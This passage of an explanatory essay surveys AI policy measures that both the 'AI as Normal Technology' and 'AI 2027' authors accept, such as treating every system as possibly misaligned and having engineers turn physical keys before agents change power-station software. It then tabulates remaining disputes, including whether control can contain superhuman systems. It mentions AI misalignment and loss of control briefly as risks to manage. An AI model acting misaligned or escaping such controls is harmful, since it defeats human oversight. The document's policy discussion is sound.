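Such disagreements may matter less when governments choose what to prepare. When Mengesha and colleagues ranked their 13 capabilities under several decision rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis on their own, which favoured containing systems already in use. If a fuller study confirms this, governments could start preparing before they agree on how much risk to accept.

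### Measures that both camps accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the authors of *AI 2027*, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had expected to find sharp disagreements about the near future and were surprised at how few there were. They endorsed these measures:

- Companies and governments should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe.
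- Current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and should explain why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should examine models during training as well as at the end.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have legal protection.
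- Governments should employ people who can understand and test AI systems.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities.

They also favour more alignment research and think that using AI throughout the economy is generally good. Existing laws already impose some of the reporting and auditing duties.

Luuk's recommendation to limit what AI agents may do and know, however intelligent they are, would fit on this list. For purely digital settings, where such limits are weakest, he suggests adding physical steps. For example, an engineer might have to turn a key at a power station before an agent could change the station's software.

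These five people don't represent everyone, since Huang wants no new rules yet and Sanders wants a ban. But the agreement among the five is informative because they disagree so strongly about the long term. They even agree that the development and use of "strong AGI" within a decade would show that AI had stopped being normal. Strong AGI is a system that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs. They warn that even the easy measures will be hard to enact.

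The remaining conflicts concern more drastic measures and how far to trust control:

| Issue | Narayanan and Kapoor | People who expect a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Encourage releases cautiously for now | Barnett would prevent the release of any catastrophically dangerous model |
| Limits on who can build powerful AI | Generally oppose them | Barnett would prepare them now; the AI Futures Project supports some treaties and rules for companies |
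| Control without alignment | Can manage much of the risk | The *AI 2027* authors expect it to fail as systems become superhuman |
| Probability estimates | Too unreliable to justify restrictions | The AI Futures Project would weigh them with other evidence |

The conflict over open weights is narrower than it looks for now. The AI Futures Project expects companies' private models to become dangerous long before open ones do. It is happy to concentrate on the private ones, and doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the companies alone. The conflict will become harder to avoid if an open model approaches the same level of danger. Since nobody can undo a release, even a supporter of openness has a reason to accept careful tests first. The tests would delay researchers and defenders who want to use the model, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as passing.

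Ordinary test scores may not settle that. The Asterisk statement says AI could match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect many human jobs to survive this. The two groups are working on measures that would distinguish their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their ranking of AI agents into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field, although they think slow adoption might still delay the effects.
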